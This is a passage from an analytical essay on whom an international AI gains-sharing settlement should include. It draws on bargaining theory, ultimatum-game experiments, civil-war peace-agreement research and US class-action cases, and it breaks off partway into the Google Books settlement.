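Suppose a call-centre worker asks why she should accept the agreement as legitimate. A defender of the all-affected principle would have to show that she had influence in proportion to what she stood to lose. Abizadeh would ask whether the agreement coerced her and, if so, whether she could take part in justifying it as an equal. Buchanan and Tullock would ask whether she consented to the agreement, or had earlier consented to a rule that let others outvote her. A negotiator relying on the power principle could tell her only that resistance would fail. That might explain why she complies, but it gives her no reason to think the agreement is legitimate.

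The original list of two states and three firms fails under all four principles. The country that makes the machines can block the agreement, so it belongs on the list even under the power principle. The other three principles would also include AI developers abroad and ordinary residents, who at least need governments that answer to them. The principles differ mainly on people who are poor, far away or not yet born, and who can neither break the agreement nor be said to live under its rules.

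The most important question here is how far the agreement coerces outsiders. If it only moves money within the two states, the all-subjected principle gives a short list of parties and the all-affected principle gives a very long one. If the two states enforce their licences worldwide, or if every other country must accept the firms' terms to get advanced AI at all, the two lists become nearly the same. They would differ again if those countries had a good alternative supplier.

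What would have happened without the agreement also matters. If AI was going to replace the call-centre workers within a year regardless of the phone rules, the agreement costs them about $5,000 each in total, and their case for a veto is weak. If the rules would have protected their jobs for twenty years, the agreement costs them about $100,000 each.

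## How the list of parties changes the baseline and the shares

Negotiators can change who gains from an agreement just by changing the list of parties. Each party has its own baseline, and each added party has a claim on the same surplus.

### Losers inside a country

Suppose an AI agreement raises a country's income from 100 to 140. The income of its owners of land and shares rises from 40 to 90, and the income of its workers falls from 60 to 50. The agreement is a Pareto improvement among states but not among people, because the workers lose 10. If the owners transfer 10 to the workers, it becomes a Pareto improvement among people too.

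Workers who only receive compensation still do worse than workers who take part in the bargaining. Assume that both groups stay where they are if the talks fail, and that the parties split the surplus of 40 equally. Each group then gains 20.

| | Before | Agreement among states | With compensation | With workers as a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 40 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Workers | 60 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
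| Country | 100 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

The owners gain 40 if they compensate the workers and 20 if they have to bargain with them. So even owners who want to harm nobody may prefer to keep the workers off the list.

A finer list can also reveal more losers. Suppose clerks and nurses each had 30 of the workers' original 60, and that after the transfer the clerks have 20 and the nurses 40. The workers as a group have lost nothing, but the clerks have lost a third of their share. Only a list of individuals would be sure to reveal every such loss, but giving each individual a veto is unworkable.

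How a country approves an agreement can protect some of its members. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi model two countries negotiating a treaty that creates winners and losers in each. A country that needs a larger majority to ratify the treaty gets a larger total share and divides it more equally, probably because the terms have to satisfy more of its people. A country that leaves the talks to a few delegates gets a smaller total share and divides it less equally, although a larger delegation reduces the inequality. The workers in the example might therefore do better if the agreement needed two-thirds of the votes in a referendum than if a trade minister could sign it alone.

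Yoo and Sethi also find that in their model, a country's total share doesn't depend on how many members it has, so members of a country of a thousand get much less on average than members of a country of ten.

### Why two parties can get less by merging

Three parties have to agree on how to divide 120, and none of them gets anything if the talks fail. They are equally good bargainers, so each gets 40. Two of them then merge and negotiate as one. If the merged pair and the outsider split the 120 equally, the pair gets 60, or 30 for each member, and the outsider's share rises from 40 to 60.

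The economist John Harsanyi described this *joint-bargaining paradox* in 1977. People usually join forces to become stronger, but in this example each party already has a veto, because nobody gets anything without unanimous agreement. A merger reduces the three vetoes to two. A factory worker can gain strength by joining a union because the factory can run without one worker but not without all of them.

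The same result follows from the standard mathematical solution to bargaining problems, which John Nash published in 1950. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. When three separate parties divide 120, the product is largest if each gets 40 (40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000). *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* (Chae and Heidhues) extends this to groups by treating each group as a single "institutional player" that combines its members' preferences. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) studies the resulting formula, in which each of *p* groups gets 1/*p* of the total and shares it equally among its members. With two groups, the outsider gets half and each member of the pair gets a quarter.

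Chae and Heidhues attribute the paradox to the number of "rights to talk." Three separate parties have three such rights, but when two of them merge, the pair shares one, which helps the outsider. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines this right as the right to make a proposal. In this model, each group picks a member at random to draft an offer, which the other members have to approve. A lottery then selects one group's offer, and everyone outside that group must accept or reject it. After a rejection, the talks usually start again, but there is some chance that the group that made the offer has to leave with only what it could get alone.

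If every group has the same chance in the lottery, the outsider makes the chosen offer half the time and each member of the pair only a quarter of the time. Vidal-Puga instead gives a group of two twice the chance of a group of one. Each person then makes the chosen offer a third of the time, as before the merger, and each gets 40 again. In another example, the parties can get something without a full agreement, and two of them hold 109 units each and the third 280. Merging would leave the pair with 108 each under the equal lottery and 112 each under the lottery weighted by size. Vidal-Puga (2012) later showed that the weighted version removes the paradox in any "convex" game, where a participant adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one.

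These lotteries are two of many possible rules. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) shows that a few reasonable-looking conditions lead to a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power, α. The conditions don't determine α, so somebody has to choose it.

| How the merged pair counts | Each member of the pair | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
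| As one party (α = 0) | 30 | 60 |
| By the square root of its size (α = ½) | 35 | 50 |
| As two parties (α = 1) | 40 | 40 |

The paradox also disappears if the members of a group don't have to bargain as a single party. Imai and Watanabe (2005) model this in *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, where the parties can first sign contracts to pool their winnings and redistribute them. They all end up in one group, but each can expect the same payoff as without the contracts. Imai explains in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that members of such a group lose nothing by joining because they can still act individually in the bargaining.

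Imai also found that a contract between the merging parties can make a merger profitable. Suppose two of the three parties care less and less about each extra dollar (their utility is the square root of what they receive), which makes them settle for less. Bargaining separately over 120, they get 30 each and the third party gets 60. If they merge and bargain as either would alone, they get only 40 in total. But if they agree that one partner's share will grow with the square of the pair's total, that partner has a strong reason to hold out for more, and the pair gets 80.

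Governments that want to form a bloc in talks over AI should therefore consider what they would give up. Twenty countries that each have a veto could lose by trading them for a single one, but they have much less to lose if none of them has a veto, which is more likely for countries without leading AI companies. Bergantiños and colleagues add that the paradox matters less where members can't leave their group, as when countries, seen as groups of local governments, negotiate over greenhouse gases.

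### When the pair has something to fall back on

A merger can also pay if the pair could earn something without the outsider. Suppose two countries could together get *F* by selling their minerals elsewhere, although neither could get anything alone. If they bargain as one party, *F* becomes their baseline. They get *F* plus half of what remains:

*F* + (120 − *F*)/2 = 60 + *F*/2

Bargaining separately, with no account taken of *F*, they would get 80 between them. Merging therefore pays if *F* is more than 40.

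Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, propose a way to take account of *F* without a merger. Before dividing the gains, they subtract only what each individual could get alone. What a group could get by acting together only sets a minimum for its members' combined share. If the two countries could get 60 together elsewhere, equal shares of 40 already give them 80, so the shares stay the same. If they could get 90, they get exactly 90.

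| What the pair could get elsewhere | Separate parties (Vohra and Ray) | Pair merged into one party |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 40 and 40 | 30, 30 and 60 |
| 60 | 40, 40 and 40 | 45, 45 and 30 |
| 90 | 45, 45 and 30 | 52.5, 52.5 and 15 |

In the bottom row, the pair has the same minerals and buyers in both columns. The outsider still loses half its share when the pair becomes a single party, because the pair can then demand 90 plus half the surplus instead of only 90.

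### An experiment on joint bargaining

In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* (CIRANO, 1999), Berninghaus, Güth and Keser tested what people do when they can choose whether to merge. They recruited 144 students at the University of Karlsruhe in Germany. In each of 20 rounds, two partners faced an outsider. If both partners voted to merge, they jointly divided 194 units with the outsider and shared their winnings equally. Otherwise, each partner divided 97 units with the outsider separately.

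Each side named a demand and a lower bottom line. If the two demands fitted within the total, each side got its demand. If only the bottom lines fitted, each side got its bottom line. Otherwise the talks failed, and each side got only a small fallback payment. In separate talks, the payment was 0 for the weaker partner, 24 for the stronger partner and 11 for the outsider. In merged talks, it was 36 for the partners together and 22 for the outsider.

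| Units per round | Separate, predicted | Separate, actual | Merged, predicted | Merged, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker partner | 43 | 41.0 | 52 | 42.1 |
| Stronger partner | 55 | 44.5 | 52 | 42.1 |
| Outsider | 96 | 84.6 | 90 | 69.8 |

Nash's solution predicted that the stronger partner would lose 3 units by merging, and therefore that no mergers would occur, but 40 percent of the bargaining was joint. The weaker partners voted to merge 77 percent of the time and the stronger ones 51 percent. Merging made no statistically significant difference to either partner's payoff, but it reduced the outsider's payoff by 14.83 units, more than twice the predicted loss of 6.

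No party received most of what the outsider lost. Joint talks failed 22.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for separate talks. *Unity suggests strength* (2003), the later journal version, attributes the outsider's loss to these failures, and the failures to the merged partners' higher ambitions. For example, stronger partners who voted to merge demanded an average of 56.7 units per person for joint talks, while those who voted against merging demanded 46.5. Outsiders also set a lower bottom line against a merged pair than against either partner alone.

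The experiment doesn't test the example with 120 units, because its partners could hold separate talks over separate sums, while the parties in the example all had to agree on one division. Merging also gave the partners a better joint fallback, which should have raised their combined payoff from 98 to 104. And because the partners chose whether to merge, the results may partly reflect how people who like to merge behave, rather than how merging affects people in general. But the experiment makes Nash's solution look like a poor guide to how real people would divide the gains from AI. *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* (Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler, 2002) reports a similar conclusion from a simpler version with only two possible contracts. Its participants responded sensibly to the strategic situation, but not in the way the theory predicted.

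Two theoretical models also suggest that groups bargain harder. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023), members who disagree about strategy all favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, because the other side's response shows how determined that side is and so helps settle the disagreement. In Konrad (2014), governments that must all approve a deal with an outsider who has incomplete information gain bargaining power as a group, but their talks may fail more often. A bloc of countries without frontier AI might therefore win better terms from the United States and China than its members could separately, but with a greater risk of getting nothing.

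### The cost of admitting another party

In Drexler's example of thousandfold growth, two actors start with half a unit each and end with 500 each. If they admit a third, who brings nothing to the deal but gets an equal share, each of the original two ends with 333. They lose a third of their gain in resources, but only about 6 percent of their gain in utility on Drexler's logarithmic scale (ln 1.5 / ln 1,000).

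The original two parties gain less as more parties join. With *N* equal sharers, each gets 1,000/*N*, and the utility gain of the original two is ln(2,000/*N*).

| Equal sharers | Each receives | Utility gain of the original two | Part of that gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 6.91 | None |
| 3 | 333 | 6.50 | 6% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.30 | 23% |
| 193 (the UN's members) | 5.2 | 2.34 | 66% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 | All of it |

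If more than 2,000 people shared equally, the original two would be worse off than before the growth. If 8.3 billion people shared equally, each of the original two would have about a four-millionth of what they started with. They would refuse that split, even though the world had become a thousand times richer.

This argument against including everyone depends on the assumption that two actors own everything at the start. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or roughly $14,500 per person. Equal division after growth helps everyone who now receives less than today's average multiplied by the growth factor. If output grew by half, an equal share would be about $21,700, far below today's output per person in the United States of around $91,000. Output would have to grow more than sixfold before equal division left the average American better off. After thousandfold growth, an equal share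 would be $14.5 million a year, and very few people now receive more than that.

The original two could also include billions of people without giving them equal shares. If they put a tenth of the final total into a pool for everyone else and kept 450 each, they would lose about 1.5 percent of their utility gain, whether the pool had a thousand members or eight billion. Each new member would reduce only the payments to other members of the pool. The original two would therefore have little reason to object to a long list of beneficiaries, but people already on the list might.

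### Equal shares for unequal states

Governments may agree to equal shares for all states because each has one vote at the United Nations. If a fund divided $1 trillion a year equally among the 193 UN members, each would get about $5.2 billion. India has about 1.47 billion people, and Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, has about 9,500.

| Rule | Per person in India | Per person in Tuvalu | Tuvalu's total |
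|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for states | $3.50 | $545,000 | $5.2 billion |
| Equal shares for people | $120 | $120 | $1.1 million |
| 1% shared equally among states, the rest among people | $119 | $5,600 | $53 million |

If every state gets an equal share, someone in Tuvalu gets about 155,000 times as much as someone in India. Making each state's share proportional to the square root of its population (α = ½ in Chae and Moulin's family) would reduce that ratio to nearly 400.

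Equal shares for states would also penalize countries for uniting. The 27 members of the European Union have about 450 million people. As separate parties, they would receive $140 billion, or about $310 per person. As one party on a list of 167, they would receive $6 billion, or about $13 per person. This is the joint-bargaining paradox on a larger scale. Equal shares would also give regions that want independence a financial reason to seek it.

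Equal shares for people are much easier to justify to an Indian, but Tuvalu's $1.1 million might not be worth the cost of years of negotiations. The mixed rule solves that problem by giving Tuvalu nearly 50 times as much as equal shares for people would, at a cost to each Indian of a little over $1 a year. States could also keep an equal vote on the terms while dividing the money by population.

### The baseline each candidate brings

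So far the examples have taken each party's baseline as given. In a real negotiation the parties would argue about it, because a party with a higher baseline can demand a larger share.

| Candidate | Baseline it would probably use | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| States | National income and security if the talks fail | Whether a state that threatens others can count the effect of its threats |
| Firms and owners | Expected profits under present law | Whether governments would have changed the law anyway |
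| Individual people | Their own living standard, now or without the agreement | Whether AI would have taken their jobs in any case |
| Humanity | The world without a settlement, or a share that it already owns | Whether anyone owned AI's gains in common beforehand |
| Future generations | Possibly none | What standard should replace it |

States' baselines are especially easy to manipulate. Suppose two states can divide 100 if they agree and would get 30 each if they don't. The surplus is 40, and if they split it equally, each gets 50. If one state can credibly threaten sanctions that would cut the other's fallback to 10, the surplus becomes 60 and the threatened state gets only 40. It has lost 10 although nobody has imposed any sanctions. A settlement could limit this by measuring gains from the present, though a country that expects to grow quickly without a deal would object.

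The dispute between firms and humanity is about ownership. Suppose AI companies expect to earn 100 and offer to pay 10 into a fund for everyone. If the companies own the whole 100, humanity's baseline is zero and it gains 10. If humanity already owns a fifth of the earnings because AI depends on shared knowledge, its baseline is 20 and the same payment leaves it 10 short. Bargaining theory can't settle who owns what, because it takes the baselines as given.

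A baseline for humanity can hide individual losses, just as a baseline for a country can. If the world's income rises from 100 to 140, humanity as a single party has gained 40 even if a billion people have lost their livelihoods. Individual baselines would show those losses, but a court or claims office would have to estimate what each person would have earned without the agreement.

The unborn may have no baseline, because most of them would never have existed without the settlement (the non-identity problem). A guardian who bargains for them still needs a baseline figure to put into the formula.

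Suppose people now alive and the guardian of an equally large later generation are dividing 100 units, and the living would have 40 without an agreement. Each side gets its baseline plus half the surplus. If the guardian's baseline is zero, the surplus is 60, so the living get 70 and the later generation gets 30. If the guardian's baseline is a minimum standard of 20 that everyone is owed, the surplus is 40, so the living get 60 and the later generation gets 40. Raising the minimum by 20 gives the later generation 10 more, but the living would choose the minimum, and any increase would reduce their own share.

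## Whether leaving groups out makes agreements fail

People now alive can offer later generations very little, partly because the unborn can't wreck an agreement. Existing groups sometimes can, so advocates of broad inclusion say that it makes agreements last. Advocates of a short list of parties say that broad talks rarely produce an agreement at all.

Inviting more groups could make an agreement both harder to reach and more likely to last. Suppose negotiators who invite everyone reach an agreement half the time, and 80 percent of their agreements last. Negotiators who invite only the main powers reach one 80 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of their agreements last. Out of 100 attempts, the broad talks produce 40 lasting agreements and the narrow talks produce 48. Nobody has figures like these for AI, so the evidence comes mostly from civil wars and from experiments with small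 sums of money.

### A third person with no say

In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers even though refusing costs them money.

The economists Werner Güth and Eric van Damme tested bargaining between two people when a third could receive money but had no say. A proposer divided 120 points among the three, and if the responder refused, all three got nothing. When responders could see the whole division, experienced proposers typically kept about 70 points, gave the responder about 40 and the silent person about 10. Responders hardly ever refused these offers. Kagel and Wolfe (2000) report in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* that no refusal in the experiment could be attributed to the silent person's low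 share.

Proposers' offers depended heavily on what the responder could see. When responders saw only their own share, proposers cut the silent person's share to near the minimum of 5 points. When responders saw only the silent person's share, proposers gave the responder even less than the silent person. The proposers seem to have been generous mainly with shares that the responder, who had a veto, could see.

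Kagel and Wolfe tested whether responders would take more notice of the third person if a refusal changed what that person got. Each proposer divided $15 with two other people, without knowing which of them would get to accept or refuse the offer. After a refusal, the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the third person received a fixed sum. In one version, the third person instead lost $10 from a starting balance of $15.

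| Result of a refusal for the third person | Offers refused |
|---|---|
| Loses $10 | 14% |
| Gets nothing | 21% |
| Gets $1 | 15% |
| Gets $3 | 18% |
| Gets $12 | 22% |

Responders refused about as often in the $12 version as when the third person got nothing. Two leading theories of fairness, which assume that people dislike having less than others, predicted almost no refusals in that version, because refusing would leave the responder $12 behind the third person. Responders refused slightly less often when refusing would cost the third person $10, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most apparently cared about their own share and the proposer's behaviour. Responders refused 80 percent of offers below $2.50 and only 12 percent of higher ones.

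The third person still did much better than in Güth and van Damme's experiment. Seventy-one percent of proposals gave the other two people equal amounts, and the median division was $7 for the proposer and $4 for each of the others. Proposers were probably more generous because they didn't know whom they would need to satisfy. Countries that sign an AI settlement before they know which of them will be able to block it might be more generous for the same reason. This would not help a farmer in Malawi, who has no prospect of a veto.

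People may pay more attention to each other when they all have some power. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, let either of two responders block the proposal. About half of the responders took the other's share into account. Some refused proposals that gave the other too little, and some refused proposals that gave the other too much.

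Although some experiments find that people neglect the powerless, Schwaninger (2022), in *Sharing with the powerless third*, let people bargain freely and found that some pairs gave money to a powerless third person while keeping equal amounts for themselves. But the same people gave very different amounts depending on whom they were bargaining with, so the third person's income depended on which two people happened to meet.

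Group loyalty can also reduce what an outsider gets. In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, people who shared a group identity gave less to a minority player than to a fellow member of the majority. Negotiators for an AI settlement would be much more loyal to their countries and voters than participants are to a group created for an experiment.

### Paying to leave someone out

Riedl and Okada (2005), in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, gave proposers a choice between dividing a sum among three people and dividing a smaller sum with only one other person. The person left out got nothing. In the working-paper version, Okada and Riedl (1999) report that the smaller sum was between 6.7 and 30 percent less than the full sum. A large majority of proposers still chose to divide the smaller sum.

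Suppose three people can divide 100, or two can divide 90. Responders will refuse any offer below 30 in the group of three and below 40 in the pair.

| | Proposer | First responder | Second responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three included | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| One left out | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |

The proposer and the chosen partner each gain 10, but the group loses 10 overall. The proposer leaves someone out because each extra person with a veto must also be satisfied. Okada and Riedl concluded that the proposers' selfishness, together with the responders' willingness to punish unfair offers, led to the exclusion.

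Between a sixth and almost a third of the participants ended up excluded. A group could leave out only one of its three members, so at least half of the groups, and nearly all of them in some versions, must have chosen the smaller deal. Riedl and Výrašteková note that the chosen partners did not punish proposers for the exclusion.

Exclusion is also common when no single person makes the proposals. In *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015), groups of three bargained in real time over a series of payments, which they received only while a majority agreed on how to divide them. The most common agreement split the payments equally between two people and gave the third nothing.

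These experiments suggest a dilemma for poor countries that want a place in an AI settlement. If they accept a share without a veto, they may be treated like the silent person in Güth and van Damme's experiment. If they insist on a veto, the richer countries may prefer a smaller deal without them. Fixing a minimum share before the talks would reduce these risks, but someone with power would have to agree to it first.

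### Spoilers and vetoes in civil wars

An armed group left out of a peace agreement can go on fighting, whereas a person left out of a laboratory game can only go home with less money. The political scientist Stephen Stedman used the term *spoilers* for leaders and groups who believe a negotiated peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. He introduced the idea in 1997 and set it out again in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000).

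Stedman worked from case studies, mainly of Rwanda, Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. Rwanda's 1993 peace agreement left an extremist Hutu party out of the transitional government, and members of that party took part in the genocide the next year, but so did extremists inside the existing regime. Signing an agreement did not stop other groups from becoming spoilers. In Angola the rebel movement UNITA signed an agreement in 1991, lost an election in 1992 and went back to war. The Khmer Rouge signed Cambodia's agreement in 1991 but refused to disarm, and the United Nations held elections without it in 1993.

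Stedman thought the right response depended on what a spoiler wanted. A group with limited aims, such as safety for its members, may settle for a place in the agreement, while a group that wants total power will probably accept a place only until it sees a chance to take the rest. It is hard to tell them apart in advance. His cases also can't show how often exclusion leads to violence, because he chose them to study how third parties dealt with spoilers.

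Calling a group a "spoiler" also implies that the peace on offer deserves support. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on conflict and development, badly designed or imposed peace processes can encourage spoiling, and spoilers don't necessarily doom a process. If a country resisted an AI agreement because the agreement would make it poorer, the signers might call it a spoiler while everyone else saw it as a victim.

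Advocates of a short list can cite the political scientist David Cunningham. In a 2006 article, he used monthly data on the parties to civil wars since the Second World War and found that wars lasted longer when there were more "veto players", groups that could block a settlement. He extended the analysis to more than 200 wars in *Barriers to Peace in Civil War*, and found that those with more veto players lasted much longer, killed more people and were followed by shorter periods of peace.

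With more veto players, fewer terms are acceptable to all of them, and the holdout problem that Buchanan and Tullock described becomes worse.

But Cunningham counted groups that could already block peace, whether or not anyone invited them to the talks. Such a group keeps its weapons when it is left out. His results are therefore a good reason not to create new vetoes over an AI settlement, for example by giving one to each of the 193 UN members. They are a poor reason to leave out a country that can already block the settlement, such as the one that makes the only suitable chip-making machines.

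### Agreements that omit some rebels

In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) directly tested whether leaving groups out makes agreements fail. She studied 82 peace agreements in 40 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2004, some of which left out one or more rebel groups. She counted peace as having failed if fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year, starting from the year after the agreement.

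Nilsson distinguished peace among the signatories from peace in the whole country. In 1991, for example, Colombia's government signed an agreement with a rebel group called the EPL, while two larger groups, the FARC and the ELN, fought on. Peace between the government and the EPL lasted 13 years by her measure, but Colombia as a whole had no peace.

The table gives her estimates after allowing for factors such as the war's intensity and the presence of peacekeepers. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from her published test statistics.

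| Comparison | Change in the risk of fighting | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country, if the agreement omits a rebel group | +84% | +8% to +210% |
| Signatories only, if the agreement omits a rebel group | −25% | −60% to +40% |
| A group that hasn't signed, compared with one that has | +100% | +30% to +210% |
| Signatories, if an outside group is fighting | +5% | −60% to +170% |

Agreements that left out a group were followed by more fighting overall, but Nilsson found no sign that the signatories themselves became more likely to fight. She estimated that a group that signed could expect about eight years of peace and one that didn't about two. Her explanation is that signatories expect the outsiders to keep fighting, so they sign only if the agreement is worth having anyway. For example, the Philippine government's 1996 agreement with one Muslim rebel movement survived although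 two other groups kept fighting.

Nilsson concludes that excluding groups doesn't affect the signatories' commitment to peace, but the ranges around her estimates are too wide to support such a strong conclusion. Fighting among signatories resumed only 29 times in her main data. Her results are compatible with violence involving excluded groups having no effect on signatories, or more than doubling their risk of renewed fighting.

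Much of the 84 percent increase may come from wars that never stopped, as in Colombia. The agreement with the EPL didn't cause the FARC to fight, and without it Colombia might have had three rebel groups at war instead of two. Nilsson accepts that she can't say whether a partial agreement is better than none, because she studied only conflicts that produced an agreement. The increase was also no longer statistically significant when she controlled for the number of warring parties differently.

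In another of Nilsson's checks, agreements that shared political, military or territorial power had about half the risk of renewed fighting. When she added power sharing to her comparison of groups inside and outside an agreement, signing no longer had a statistically significant effect. She left it out of her main comparison because outsiders rarely get anything and because sharing power may be one reason signatories keep the peace. So the groups that signed may have stopped fighting because of what they received, and her data can't easily separate that from the effect of having agreed. Separating the two would help to show whether a country needs to take part in talks over AI or would be content with a reliable share of the gains.

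### Civil society and women who sign

Churches, trade unions and human rights groups rarely have armies, so they usually can't restart a war, but including them might make an agreement more legitimate or put pressure on leaders to keep it. *Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson 2012) was the first statistical study of whether including such groups makes peace more likely to last. It used peace agreements from after the Cold War and found that the risk of peace failing was 64 percent lower when an agreement included civil society groups.

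The link remained after she allowed for economic development and for how long and deadly the conflict had been, according to an article based on her research and published by the peacebuilding organization Conciliation Resources. The article also calls for research on which groups matter, how deeply they need to be involved, and why inclusion seems to help in some conflicts but not in others. These questions matter because inclusion can mean anything from a seat in the talks to a small role in carrying out the agreement.

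Other researchers studied 82 peace agreements from 42 conflicts between 1989 and 2011. Agreements with women among the signatories, whether for a warring party or for civil society, tended to last longer. They also contained more political reforms, and the parties carried out more of their promises. The researchers tried to account for the effects of peacekeepers and of civil society in general. But only about a tenth of peace agreements in this period had any women signatories, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result. Peace also tends to last longer in countries where women already have more equal status, and those countries may be more likely to send women to the talks.

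### Why easier conflicts can mislead

The same problem affects every comparison between broad and narrow agreements. Negotiators don't invite groups at random, and inviting everyone may be easier when the conflict is already close to ending.

Suppose there are 100 easy conflicts, in which 80 percent of agreements last, and 100 hard ones, in which 40 percent last. Including more groups in the talks doesn't change either rate, but negotiators include them in 80 of the easy conflicts and only 20 of the hard ones.

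| | Easy conflicts | Hard conflicts | Agreements that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad talks | 80 | 20 | 64 + 8 = 72 of 100 |
| Narrow talks | 20 | 80 | 16 + 32 = 48 of 100 |

A researcher who couldn't tell easy conflicts from hard ones would find that broad agreements were 24 percentage points more likely to last, and might wrongly credit inclusion. Statistical controls help only if they capture what makes a conflict easy. Researchers can measure deaths and national income, but not how tired commanders are of fighting. Nilsson mentions that some groups had stopped fighting before they signed, although they may have stopped because they expected a deal.

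Inclusion could also look worse than it is in these studies if mediators invite more groups to talks over the most dangerous conflicts because narrower talks have already failed there. But the studies leave out broad talks that collapse without an agreement, so if including more groups makes talks harder to finish, inclusion will look better than it is.

Findings about civil war can also depend on which conflicts count as civil wars and when each one began and ended. When political scientists re-ran several studies using a new list of conflicts from 1945 to 2016 that changed both, the results often weakened or disappeared. Inclusion may still have an effect, but a figure such as 64 percent is probably better read as a sign of a link than as a forecast of what inviting one more group would achieve.

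### How far the results carry over to AI

The experiments are probably most useful as a warning about how people who can't block an agreement are treated. Students with a few dollars at stake mostly let a silent person go short, and we have little reason to expect more from diplomats who answer to their own voters. But including a third person in the experiments used up a large part of a small pot. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, as in Drexler's example, a decent share for everyone would cost the main parties much less.

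Large sums could also make refusals rarer. A student may give up $2 to punish a greedy proposer, but a government would find it hard to give up $20 billion a year because another country was getting nothing. The parties' sense of fairness would then protect poor countries even less than the experiments suggest.

The civil war studies are more relevant to groups that can do serious damage, such as a nuclear-armed state or a country that controls part of the chip supply. The case for including these groups is fairly strong, because outsiders that can fight often do. But an AI settlement would usually fail in other ways. A company might move its business or a new government might stop paying, and neither would appear in data on battle deaths. Outsiders might also turn to courts or elections instead of weapons.

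The argument that exclusion makes agreements fail is weak for most of the people an AI settlement might leave out. Two million call-centre workers in a foreign country probably couldn't bring down an agreement between two large states and three firms. People who think those workers should have a say will do better to argue that the agreement harms them than that it will collapse without them. The main exception is a country that is too weak to cause trouble at the start but may grow stronger. Nilsson's data cover 16 years, while a settlement might run for fifty.

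A better experiment would randomly assign the third person to one of three positions: no share, a guaranteed share without a vote, or a share with a veto. The pot would grow for as long as the agreement lasted, and the third person could pay to disrupt the agreement. Researchers could then see how often each arrangement produced an agreement, how long the agreements lasted, and whether a share without a vote was enough to keep the third person from disrupting them.

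Researchers could gather evidence from real AI deals by studying negotiations over data centres, since companies bargain with many local governments over taxes, electricity and jobs. A state could pay for residents to send their own delegates to the talks in a randomly chosen half of the towns. Researchers would need to follow every negotiation, including those that ended without a deal, and check ten years later which agreements the parties had kept, changed or abandoned. Such a trial would provide less evidence about a treaty between nuclear powers, since there will never be enough of those to compare.

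## How excluded groups can contest or overturn an agreement

People too weak to wreck an agreement may still be able to challenge it in court, persuade their own government to reject it, or find another way to get what it denies them. Each route requires something many outsiders lack, such as a legal claim, a state of their own, or a product the parties need.

### How American courts bind absent people

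In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the result can bind them all. If a company overcharges ten million customers by $30 each, few would sue alone, but one case could recover $300 million. The company also benefits from settling, because it ends ten million possible lawsuits at once. But the few who sue may want something different from the people they represent, and an AI settlement signed by representatives would carry the same risk.

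The basic limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). About 500 landowners in part of Chicago had supposedly agreed not to sell or rent property to Black people. The agreement would take effect only if the owners of 95 percent of the street frontage signed it. In an early lawsuit, both sides told the court that enough owners had signed, and the court enforced the agreement. When the Hansberrys, a Black family, later bought land in the area, other owners sued them. The trial court found that the owners of only about 54 percent of the frontage had signed. But the Illinois courts ruled that the Hansberrys could not rely on this, because the first lawsuit had bound everyone with land under the agreement.

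The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that a judgment can bind absent people only if the procedure "fairly insures the protection of the interests of absent parties." The woman who brought the first lawsuit wanted to enforce the agreement, so she could not represent people who wanted to resist it. The Court did not rule on racial agreements themselves, and American courts went on enforcing valid ones until 1948.

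Honest representatives can also have conflicting interests. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), 20 former asbestos manufacturers had negotiated one settlement to cover hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, who had been exposed to their products. Those already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while those who might not fall ill for decades needed a fund that would keep its value. The same nine people represented both groups, and the settlement did not adjust payments for inflation. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, a $100,000 payment claimed 30 years later would be worth only about $41,000.

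The Court refused to let the settlement bind such a mixed group, finding "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation." It also doubted that any notice could reach so many people who didn't know they were involved. A settlement over jobs lost to AI would face both problems. A clerk who had already lost her job would want cash, while a nurse who might lose his in 2045 would want the money invested. They would need separate representatives, and the nurse might ignore a letter telling him to protect a claim he didn't yet have.

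The objectors in *Amchem* won, but the people they protected did not necessarily end up better off. Congress never created the national compensation scheme that many judges had asked for. Many asbestos companies later went bankrupt, and the trusts that took over their debts often pay only part of each claim.

### Google Books

Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued the next year. Under their proposed settlement, Google would have paid $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned. It could then have sold online access to out-of-print books unless the owners told it to stop.

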